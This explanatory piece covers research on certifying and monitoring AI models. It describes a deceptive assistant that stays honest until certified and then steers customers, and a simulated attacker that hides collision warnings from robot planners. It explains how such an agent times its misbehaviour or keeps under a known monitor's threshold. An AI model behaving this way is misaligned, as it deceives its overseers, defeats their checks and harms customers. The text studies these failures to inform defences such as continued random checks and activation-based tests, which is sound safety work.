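Suppose the cloud assistant's firm certifies honest models 95% of the time and then runs certified models for a million sessions without checking them. An assistant that looks honest in every stream until it is certified will also pass 95% of the time. If it then starts steering customers in 1 session in 1,000, it will steer customers in an expected 950 sessions. The firm can't reduce that number by joining more streams before certification, testing for longer, changing the statistical test or secretly choosing test cases at random.

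One of Singh's demonstrations simulated two robots controlled by language models. The system received its certificate after three uneventful episodes, and the attacker then began hiding collision warnings from the robots' planners. In 34 of the next 36 usable episodes, the planners ordered the robots closer together than a set distance, compared with 22.5% of normal episodes. Three episodes were enough for the certificate because the test only had to rule out an event rate of 88% or more. A stricter test would have taken longer, but the attacker could have waited until it was over.

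The firm can avoid the result by making one of the assumptions false. Random checks help if they continue after certification. Independent records, such as the supplier's bills, help if the firm keeps comparing them with the assistant's sessions and can withdraw the assistant when the records look wrong. Hiding when certification happens might also help, although Singh's experiment with noisy hints suggests that a model could partly work out the timing.

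Singh also tested continued monitoring with a kind of e-process that permanently shuts an agent down when the evidence against it is strong enough. The attacker knew the monitor's rule and could see its current reading. Over 24 planned tasks, monitoring reduced the average number of violations from 12.00 to 3.81. Part of this reduction came from early shutdowns, since the monitored agents completed only about 12 tasks on average. Per completed task, violations fell from 0.50 to about 0.31. The monitor raised no alarms in 48 runs without an attack.

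Under this monitor, the excess of harmful events is guaranteed to grow no faster than roughly the square root of the number of sessions. That limit may be too loose for the cloud assistant. If a reviewer flags up to 10% of an honest assistant's sessions and the firm accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, the limit is about 3,100 extra flagged sessions in a million, so an assistant that steered 1,000 customers could stay within it.

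A new test that measures a model's internal activity could break the first assumption instead. Singh's evaluator treats the system as a black box, so the theorem doesn't cover a test that can use this activity to tell a waiting model from an honest one. Such a test could work before the model had steered anyone, while its logs, token counts and customers' bills still looked normal.
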